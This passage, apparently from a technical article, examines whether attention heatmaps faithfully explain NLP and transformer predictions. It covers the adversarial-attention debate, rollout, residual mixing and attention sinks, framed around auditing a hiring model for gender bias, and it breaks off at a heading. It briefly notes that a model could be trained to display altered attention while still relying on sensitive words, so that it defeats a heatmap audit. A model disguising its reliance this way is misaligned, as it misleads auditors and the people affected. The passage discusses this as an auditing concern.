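$$\max_{\tilde\alpha} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x, \tilde\alpha), \hat y(x, \hat\alpha)\big) \leq \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. In practice, the search optimized several such "adversarial" heatmaps at once and also favored differences among them. For many texts, it found weights whose distance from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. A heatmap with one dominant word was only slightly harder to replace than a flat one.

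The main exception was the task of detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights similar to the originals. When it predicted no diabetes, the search easily found very different weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply if the weight moves off them. A negative prediction depends on the absence of such words, which isn't tied to any particular position in the text.

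The limit of 0.01 on the change in the prediction allows a larger change in the total before $\sigma$ when the model is confident. A prediction of 0.998 corresponds to a total of 6.2, which can fall to 4.4 before the prediction drops by 0.01. Near 0.5, a change of only 0.04 in the total moves the prediction by the same amount. A repeat of the search should therefore also limit the change in the total, because otherwise a confident model will appear to depend less on its attention weights than it does.

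One of the question-answering examples is also weaker than it first appears, because both heatmaps highlight the correct answer, "garden". The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes how the search moved the weight from Sandra's "garden" to John's while the output barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the adversarial examples for question answering pick another occurrence of the correct word, which they consider unsurprising because a hidden state usually reflects the word at its own position.

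### Whether the weights are free to change

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model. A trained attention layer computes them from the hidden states, and that layer was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for every text, without using the layer to compute them. They did not show that any single model would produce all of those heatmaps.

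If the attention weights can be set freely, very different weights almost certainly exist that give the same prediction. A review in the IMDB set has 179 tokens on average, and a yes-or-no classifier reduces them to one number. The weights have to satisfy only two equations, one that fixes their sum and one that keeps the classifier's output the same, so they can vary in 177 independent directions. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might assign a low likelihood to their adversarial weights. Bibal and colleagues cite a later critique by Ju and colleagues, who argue that a model with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

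The appropriate test depends on the claim. The usual way to find out whether a model's output depends on its attention weights is to change them while holding everything else fixed, since retraining would only substitute another model. But to claim that the model could just as well have displayed a different heatmap, we need weights that an attention layer can produce.

The same issue arises in transformers, where the alternatives can be exact. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, write a head's output as $AT$, where row $j$ of $T$ is what position $j$ contributes per unit of attention. $T$ has one row per token, but its rank cannot exceed the length $d_v$ of the head's value vectors. With $d_s$ tokens, the changes to a row of weights that keep its sum and leave the output untouched therefore form a space of dimension at least

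$$d_s - d_v - 1$$

Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a 72-token biography leaves at least seven such directions in every head, and infinitely many heatmaps give exactly the same output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, in which an alternative counts only if the head could obtain it from its own queries and keys. This is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

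Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-word example, both heatmaps reduce to (0.38, 0.38, −0.19), which is unique but includes a negative weight. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, add the condition that the weights sum to one and call the result efficient attention. Both heatmaps then become (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Efficient attention can still be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that it never is. With token scores of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their projection gives (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

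Naim and Asher applied this to Wiegreffe and Pinter's models and report that the original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention. That result is hard to reconcile with their own theory. The projection gives two heatmaps the same efficient attention only if they produce the same mixed vector, but the adversary preserves only the final prediction. An average SST sentence has 19 tokens, fewer than the 128 or more numbers in a hidden state of Jain and Wallace's encoder, so the projection should normally have nothing to remove. By another distance measure in Naim and Asher's appendix, the original and adversarial versions were 0.15 apart on AG News and 0.70 apart on 20 Newsgroups.

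Even where the projection works, the unique weights it produces can misrepresent how much each word matters. Efficient attention gives the first two words equal weight, although deleting the first lowers the total by 1.2 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.03.

### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

The other objection is to exclusivity, the assumption that a prediction has only one correct explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides an explanation, but not the only one. For example, a film review may contain four damning phrases, each enough on its own for a negative prediction. A heatmap that highlights one of them can be correct even if another heatmap highlights a different one.

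Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply. They think a model in that situation should highlight all the plausible explanations, but they accept that others might be content with one sufficient explanation.

A gender audit needs more than a sufficient explanation. If a heatmap shows only one of several adequate sets of reasons for a prediction, the pale words may belong to another set. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence therefore keeps the claim that dark words matter but gives up the claim the hiring model's developer needs, which is that pale words don't matter.

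### Four tests for a trained classifier

Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the disputed experiments with four of their own, which a developer can run in order. They used Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM on the yes-or-no classification datasets. The table shows F1 scores for the four datasets they kept throughout.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Word-level model, learned weights as guide | Word-level model, adversarial weights as guide | Trained adversary (JSD from original) |
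|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.775 (0.409) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.942 (0.481) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.823 (0.514) |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.906 (0.405) |

A uniform-weights baseline trains the same model with every attention weight fixed at $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. If it performs as well as the original, the task does not require learned attention, and showing that other weights also work proves little. On AG News and 20 Newsgroups, F1 barely fell, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. On Diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention improved performance there.

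Training a model with uniform attention weights tests whether the task requires learned weights, but a particular trained model may still rely on its own. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tested both on IMDB. A model trained with uniform weights lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, while a model trained normally lost 6.3 points when the researchers imposed uniform weights afterwards. An auditor examining a model already in use should also test that model by imposing uniform weights on it.

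Training the model several times from different random seeds shows how much its heatmaps vary without any search for alternatives. This variation is a baseline for judging whether the distance found by a search is surprising. Across eight seeds, the heatmaps hardly varied on SST but varied widely on negative Diabetes cases, so it is less surprising that a search can find distant weights for those cases. Where heatmaps vary this much between seeds, a developer who retrains a model also can't use the old model's heatmaps as evidence about the new one.

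Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the attention weights a BiLSTM had learned for each text on a simpler model, which they then trained. The simpler model processes each word separately, with no access to the surrounding words. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with uniform weights. The order was the same on the other three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that learned weights are not arbitrary, because they carry information about which words matter that other models can use.

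**Training an adversary.** Train a second model $a$ to copy the predictions of the original model $b$ while keeping its attention as different as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more value on distance. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for every text, so an attention layer really computes the resulting weights. On IMDb, the adversary's heatmaps were on average 0.405 from the original's, and the adversary's F1 was 0.906, as good as the original's 0.902.

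Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that their adversary is less extreme than the text-by-text search. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept several words above 0.1. Their full results are less reassuring, because with a larger $\lambda$ the IMDb adversary reached a distance of 0.615, not far from the maximum, and still scored 0.905. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.011 for a copy trained with no reward for distance. On Diabetes, performance dropped much more at a similar distance of 0.646, with F1 falling to 0.690.

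The last step uses the adversary's weights as the guide for the word-level model. With weights from the more distant IMDb adversary, F1 was 0.700, compared with 0.863 for uniform weights. The Anemia dataset was the exception, with an F1 of 0.932. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's imbalance and to the few telltale words in its positive cases, which kept the adversary closer to the original weights.

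They treat the low scores as evidence that adversarial heatmaps are not equally good explanations, but another reading is at least as natural. The IMDb adversary predicted well from its own hidden states, so its BiLSTM had probably moved the useful information to the positions that received the weight. The word-level model has only the words at those positions, which carry little of that information. The adversary's weights could then accurately show which hidden states it used, even though they are useless as a guide to words. If so, the test is useful for detecting when a heatmap over *words* misleads, but a good score doesn't show that the heatmap is faithful to the BiLSTM.

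### What the dispute settled

Jain and Wallace showed that, for many texts, replacing a trained model's attention weights with very different ones would barely change its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it seemed, and that learned weights contain real information about words. But they also confirmed the original suspicion under a more demanding test, by finding whole models that make nearly the same predictions with different heatmaps. They say this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

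Their adversary is trained to change the heatmap while barely altering the predictions. A developer can train a model to display different attention in the same way, so a penalty on attention to sensitive words might reduce that attention without making the model depend less on those words. Neither side pursued this implication.

No one in these experiments replaced a word and compared the outputs, so the results leave open whether a hiring model whose heatmap shows a pale "she" depends on gender. The experiments also cover only English text and models with a single attention layer. In later reviews, Lopardo and colleagues see no definitive theoretical support for either side, and Bibal and colleagues consider even how to evaluate faithfulness an open question. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in a summary for AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), advise running the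 tests on each task and avoiding a "one-size-fits-all stance".

### How the answer varies by task

Vashishth and colleagues argue that both sides concluded too much from text classification. They altered the attention weights in three groups of tasks: classifying a single text, comparing two texts or using one to answer a question posed in the other, and translating. The table shows how much performance one type of attention model lost on one dataset from each group. The drop is in percentage points of accuracy, except for translation, where it is in points of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

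| Dataset | Original score | Trained with uniform weights | Uniform weights imposed after training | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (one text) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by what the weights depend on. With a single text, each position's score comes from its own hidden state and a fixed learned vector, so the weights act like a gate, which scales each hidden state up or down. With two texts, the score also depends on the second text, and in translation it depends on what the model has produced so far. They conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning in two-text tasks and translation, but not in single-text tasks.

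In the SNLI model, the classifier receives only the weighted mix of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence influences that mix only through the weights. Making the weights uniform therefore hides the second sentence completely, and accuracy falls to about 34%, which is chance level for three labels. This proves only that the output depends on the weights. Any model built this way would show the same drop, whether or not the darkest words in its heatmap were the ones that mattered. Calling the weights a gate doesn't make them uninformative, however, since a gate also controls how much each hidden state contributes.

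The division by task also doesn't hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in successive layers of BERT, performance fell substantially even on tasks with a single text. A transformer computes the weights for each position by comparing it with the others, so the description of attention as a gate no longer applies.

They also asked people to judge heatmaps. For IMDB and for a bAbI question-answering task, annotators saw a mix of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and decided whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. The annotators found the original heatmaps meaningful in 84% of IMDB cases and 98.5% of bAbI cases. Shuffling made most heatmaps meaningless on both tasks, but it reduced the share of correct predictions only from 91% to 84% on IMDB, compared with a fall from 98% to 24% on bAbI.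 It was therefore hard to tell from the annotators' judgements how differently the two models depended on the weights.

### Whether attention is at least plausible

Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, which need not be faithful to how the model made it. By that definition, a heatmap can still be an explanation even if a different heatmap gives the same prediction, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible.

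The results of such tests are mixed. Bibal and colleagues describe two studies. In one, by Sen and colleagues, people highlighted the words that mattered for classifying a text, and the attention of bidirectional recurrent models matched their choices fairly well. In the other, Mohankumar and colleagues found that attention over LSTMs often gave considerable weight to punctuation, which few people would accept as a reason for a prediction.

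Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps help people understand a model. They randomly divided 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision, into nine groups. Everyone saw images of birds and an image classifier's predictions. Eight of the nine groups also saw explanations, each group from a different method. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right.

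Five of the methods produced heatmaps over the image. People who saw these did not do statistically significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Two other methods did help. One named the concepts that influenced a prediction, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other showed what would have to change in the image for the classifier to choose a different label. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the three methods without heatmaps between 6.1 and 7.4. The heatmaps also didn't help people tell which of three networks was the most reliable.

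The study's title is misleading, however, because none of the five heatmaps shows attention weights. The classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network with no attention layer, and the maps came from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which calculate importance from gradients, internal activations or altered inputs. The result therefore counts against presenting information as heatmaps, including heatmaps from LIME and gradients, the methods that Lopardo and colleagues prefer to attention. With about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Its participants predicted a classifier's mistakes, which is a different skill from noticing that a model uses a feature it shouldn't.

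## Why attention weight and contribution differ in transformers

The models in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer that fed the classifier directly. A transformer has many layers, heads and residual connections, so attention weight and contribution can differ in more ways, and an auditor can check for each.

### The size of the value vector

A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, but a heatmap shows only the weight. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens, whose value vectors contribute 0.1 and 5 per unit of weight. The head's output is

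$$0.9(0.1) + 0.1(5) = 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.59$$

The second token supplies 0.50 of the 0.59, or 85%, although it is almost white in the heatmap.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose a correction. They rewrite a head's output at position $i$ as a weighted sum of transformed vectors,

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

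where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector and $W^O$ projects it back to the model's full width. They then measure each token's contribution by the length (norm) of its whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. An auditor can calculate this from a single run of the model and shade the words by it.

In BERT, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ was on average 22% of its mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal weights could differ thirteenfold in contribution. Rare words tended to have longer vectors. A word's rarity had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. If a hiring model built on BERT keeps this pattern, its attention weights will tend to overstate the contribution of very common words such as "she" and understate that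 of rare ones such as the name of a women's college.

A vector's length does not show its direction, so large terms can cancel. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on values of 5, −5 and 1, the first two tokens contribute 2 and −2, which cancel and leave an output of 0.2. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore multiplies the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector and by how well the vector aligns with the output. However, the output can still depend on tokens whose terms cancel. If replacing the first word changed its value from 5 to 4, the output would fall from 0.2 to −0.2.

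These corrections also cover only the head's own output, so the auditor still has to change the input and run the whole model to find out whether a large contribution there affects the prediction.

### Mixing across positions

Self-attention can move information between positions, much as the BiLSTM did in "She repairs engines". In a biography that begins "Ms Okafor practises family law", the first layer can pass information from "Ms" to the position of "practises". A high weight on "practises" in the second layer may then pass on information from "Ms" as well.

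To check whether information about the title has reached the position of "practises", an auditor can replace "Ms" with "Mr" and compare the internal vectors there. If the vectors differ, the information has reached that position, and dark shading on "practises" is no evidence that the model ignores gender. This test doesn't show whether the information affects the output.

Brunner and colleagues measured mixing across 408 passages in BERT. They calculated how sensitive the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ in layer $l$ is to each input token $x_i$, and expressed this as a share of the total:

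$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_k\|}$$

After the first layer, the token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of only 30.6% of the vector's sensitivity. That share fell to 14.4% by the sixth layer and 10.7% by the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors were more sensitive to another token than to their own.

The original tokens nevertheless remained identifiable. A linear map trained to reconstruct input tokens from last-layer vectors picked the right token out of the passage 93% of the time. This doesn't make the heatmap reliable, because the vector at "practises" can be easy to recognise as "practises" and still contain information from "Ms".

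Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, are more pessimistic. They wanted to use attention to study how language models relate specific words to general ones, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". By the middle layers, the similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially, and they conclude that deeper vectors no longer correspond cleanly to single tokens. Brunner and colleagues' results suggest a milder reading. They too found that direct comparison with the original embeddings works less and less well after the fourth layer, but their trained map still recovered most tokens. Similarity can therefore drop because the model has moved the information about a token within the vector without losing it.

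Abdelhalim and colleagues' other result is harder to explain away. When they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the heatmaps still looked linguistically structured. They describe this structure only in words, without measuring it, so it is unclear how similar the maps were. Still, a useful check on any convincing heatmap is to scramble the input or the scores and see whether the new map looks just as convincing.

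### Tracing weights back with attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to correct for mixing by tracing attention through every layer back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the weights over heads. It then adds the residual connection by assuming that each position's new vector is half attention output and half old vector. If $W_l$ is the table of weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix,

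$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

For a two-layer calculation, take only the positions of "Ms" and "practises", in that order, and suppose the weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row gives the weights for updating one position. If the model makes its prediction from the position of "practises", a heatmap of the second layer uses the bottom row of $W_2$ and gives "Ms" just 0.1. Adding the residual connection changes the tables to

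$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.40 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottom row of $A_2A_1$ is

$$0.05\,(0.95,\ 0.05) + 0.95\,(0.40,\ 0.60) = (0.43,\ 0.57)$$

Rollout gives "Ms" 0.43, more than four times its weight in the second layer. Most of this comes from the route through "practises".

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared it with a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word with a placeholder. The Spearman correlation with the leave-one-out scores was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout, and 0.70 for attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow to each word.

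The improvement from rollout and flow may not carry over to other models. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for sentiment, gradients correlated at 0.09 with raw attention, 0.13 with rollout and 0.14 with flow. A study by You and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between rollout and leave-one-out on BERT. In text generators, rollout is also biased towards the start of the text, because every later token can attend to the first words. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using either method on such a model.

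Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the normalisation steps, so it can differ greatly from what the model computes. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) shows that in DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, the rows of the rollout table are almost identical. If attention alone determined the patch vectors, they would all be nearly the same. But the model's actual patch vectors are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable.

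*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) finds that rollout tables contract more strongly with depth in the trained models it examines. It uses rollout only to describe how attention spreads, not to explain predictions. An auditor who receives a rollout heatmap of a deep model should ask for the same map from several other positions. If the maps all look alike, they may reflect the repeated multiplication more than anything about the prediction.

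### Residual connections

Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, and it turns out to be a poor one. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended their norm-based method to the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows it. They separated the part of each new vector that comes from other positions from the part that comes from the position itself, and calculated a mixing ratio:

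$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other positions}\|}{\|\text{part from other positions}\| + \|\text{part from position } i\|}$$

The table shows the average ratio per layer under different measures.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's equal split | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
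| Vector lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When the residual connection and normalisation are included, on average less than a fifth of a token's new vector comes from other tokens in the text, although the attention weights alone suggest that nearly all of it does. This share varied widely, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so no single figure would be accurate for every token.

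In the two-layer example, changing the assumption changes the share for "Ms" considerably, even though the attention weights stay the same. The share falls from 0.43 to 0.18 if attention supplies 20% of each new vector and the residual connection 80%, which is close to the measured average. It rises to 0.81 if we ignore the residual connection.

Kobayashi and colleagues' average seems to conflict with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a token accounts for under a third of its own vector after one layer. Part of the difference probably comes from how each group adds up the context. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the vectors from the other positions before measuring the length, so opposing vectors cancel, whereas Brunner and colleagues measure each token's effect separately and then add the sizes. Brunner and colleagues also include the feed-forward network, which Kobayashi and colleagues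 leave out. Whether a vector counts as "mostly its own token" or "mostly context" therefore depends on the measure used.

For an audit, the residual connection matters most where a sensitive feature has its own path to the output. Suppose a model for application forms turns each column into a vector, runs a transformer over the columns, and concatenates the final vectors as input to a classifier. Every other column could put almost no attention weight on the gender column, leaving it blank on a heatmap, but the residual connections would still carry the gender column's own vector to the classifier.

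A simple check is to set every other column's attention weight on gender to zero in all layers, then swap the gender value. Any change in the output must have come through the gender column's own position. A penalty on attention can't block this route unless the developer also removes the bypass from the architecture. In a text classifier that predicts from a special token, "she" has no such direct path, so its information has to pass through attention at some point, possibly by way of other words.

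### Averages over heads

Many heatmaps average attention weights over heads, including those from rollout as Abnar and Zuidema applied it. Suppose one of eight heads gives "she" a weight of 0.90 and the other seven give it 0.01 each. The average is about 0.12. A word that receives 0.15 from every head looks darker, although no head concentrates on it.

Heads can also attend to different parts of the input. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows maps from an image encoder in which one head highlights the foreground and another the background. Averaging those two maps would highlight the whole image. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only a small number of BERT's heads had a relevant effect on the output, so an average may consist mainly of heads that have little effect.

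To avoid counting all attention heads equally, an auditor can plot each head separately, then remove them one at a time and record how the output changes. Another option is to learn a weight for each head.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, the token that receives the most attention carries almost no content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes these tokens, called attention sinks, in most types of transformer. In BERT, they are usually the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundaries between passages. In text generators, the sink is usually the first token. In LLaMA and other widely used models, that token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In image models, sinks tend to be patches of plain background.

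The most common explanation starts from softmax. Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant at some position can't simply put zero weight on everything. During training, it can learn to put the weight on a token with a tiny value vector instead. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the short derivation. The length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors:

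$$\|o_i\| \leq \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

If 95% of the attention weight falls on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the rest on vectors of length 5, the output has a length of at most 0.345. Without the sink, it could have been as long as 5. The residual connection adds this small output to the old vector, which barely changes, even though the head's heatmap shows a strong focus on the sink.

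Kobayashi and colleagues' 2020 study supports this account. Across BERT's heads, the attention weight on the token that separates passages had a Spearman correlation of −0.69 with the length of its transformed vector, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. When the separator's weight was high, its vector tended to be short, so the token contributed little.

Changing the softmax provides more direct evidence. Su and colleagues describe a variant that adds 1 to the denominator,

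$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(x_j)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(x_k)}$$

so that the weights can sum to less than one. This cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Another replacement for softmax, which also drops the requirement that weights sum to one, removed sinks entirely.

A sink can also land on a word that an auditor cares about. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of a 40-token text put on the first position. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average was 0.563, where equal weights would give about 0.03. They then intervened on different parts of the model:

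| Intervention | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Give the first position the second position's positional vector | 0.017 |
| Set the bias in the queries to zero | 0.251 |

Erasing the first word in GPT-2's input made no difference to the attention sink at the first position, but changing that position's positional vector nearly eliminated it. GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector to every query, and the first layer turns the first positional vector into a signal that matches this bias. As a result, the first position gets a higher attention score from every later token, whatever word is there.

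If a biography starts with "She", a heatmap of a model with an attention sink at the first token will shade "She" darkly, as it would "He" or "The". To check whether position is the cause, an auditor can put a neutral token at the front of the text and see whether the dark shading moves to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that fixes for sinks may not transfer between architectures, because models that lack query biases, feed-forward networks or positional vectors also form sinks.

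Sinks also make the rest of a heatmap harder to read. If a sink takes 0.90 of the weight and "she" takes 0.04, "she" looks negligible, though it has 40% of the remaining weight. Deleting the sink and rescaling the other weights would make "she" visible, but it could also make a head that contributes almost nothing look important. Shading the heatmap by $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$ avoids both problems because it shrinks the sink without inflating the other tokens.

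### Removing sinks from vision-language models

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested what happens to the heatmap and the answers when the sinks disappear. They asked ten vision-language models about a small object at a known location in an image. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the average attention per image token.

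The keys of these tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks by editing the component of their keys in that direction, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The table shows the four models with substantial image sinks and ordinary attention, followed by one exception.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Most-attended image token lies on the object | Same answer after the edit |
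|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15% → 13% | 1% → 0% | 85% |

In the first four models, removing the sinks changed the heatmap drastically but hardly changed the answers. The sinks had received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. After the removal, their share of attention went to the sink in the text. The object received no more attention than before, and it became the darkest part of the image only because no other part now received more.

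Gemma-4 is different because most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the sink in the text. Image tokens serve as sinks instead, and their value vectors are of ordinary size, so the model does use them. A large weight on a background patch may therefore matter in one model but not in another, and an auditor has to compare value vectors or remove the patch to find out.

Zhang and colleagues say that the edited heatmap again records where the model looks. It is a better guide to the relevant object. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B's heatmap to choose which part of the image to enlarge, the chosen part missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% with the edited one. But this doesn't show that attention on the object produces the answer. When they forced the freed attention onto the image, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, and accuracy stayed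 the same.

### Whether sinks carry meaning

Luo and colleagues disagree with the view that image sinks are empty. They studied sinks that arise in the image encoder and pass into the language model. They decoded these tokens into words for 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, and the words tended to name the main subject. Models did well on questions about the whole image when these tokens were their only visual input, but did better on questions about local detail without the tokens.

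This may not contradict Zhang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues find that sinks from the image encoder and sinks that form inside the language model have large values in different components of their vectors. Zhang and colleagues seem to have removed mainly the second kind. Two of their models share an image encoder but have different language models, and image sinks held 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other.

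In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) object to treating heads that focus on a sink as idle. They removed heads one by one from a model that processes video, sound and text. Removing a head with 76% of its attention on the sink improved accuracy by 1.4%, while removing one with 78% reduced it by 3.9%. Suppressing the sink by editing its key lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 65.8% to 61.3%.

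Their explanation is that the sink's value vector, though short, adds nearly the same vector to the output at every position, like a constant bias. The result also depends on which sink an experiment removes. Zhang and colleagues' edit left the text sink in place to absorb the attention. Yoo and colleagues suppressed the main sink, so the attention had to go to tokens with content, which would disturb the model even if the sink carried no information.

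When a token adds a constant bias, it contributes to the output, but its contribution doesn't depend on which token it is. Suppose the attention sink is the first word of a biography and adds the same vector whether that word is "She" or "He". Removing the word may change the applicant's score, but swapping the pronoun would have no effect through that route. An ablation would then suggest that the model uses gender, when the effect only requires some token in first position.

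## Using attention weights to predict the effect of removing input

Raw attention weights may still be useful as data even where they mislead as a heatmap. A developer can record every head's weights, remove parts of the input, and find which heads' weights correlate with changes in the output. The developer can then judge the weights by how well they predict the effect of removing input.

### Fitting one coefficient per head

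Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2). It scores parts of a prompt, called sources, by their influence on a response that a language model has already generated. A source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. The method works as follows:

1. For each source $i$ and each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, add up the attention weights on the source's tokens and average this total over the tokens of the response. Call the result $a_{i,\ell h}$.
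2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, run the model, and record the probability it now gives to the original response. Do this for 32 random selections per prompt.
3. Give every head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and use the coefficients to turn each source's attention weights into a score $s_i$.
4. Predict the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. Adjust the coefficients, over all training prompts at once, until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded probabilities, expressed as log-odds.
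5. For a new prompt, compute the scores from its attention weights, with no ablations.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum over all heads:

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{i,\ell h}$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 prompts, which took 64,000 runs of the model. The main alternative fits a separate linear model to each prompt, much as LIME does, and requires dozens of ablations for each one.

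### A two-head example

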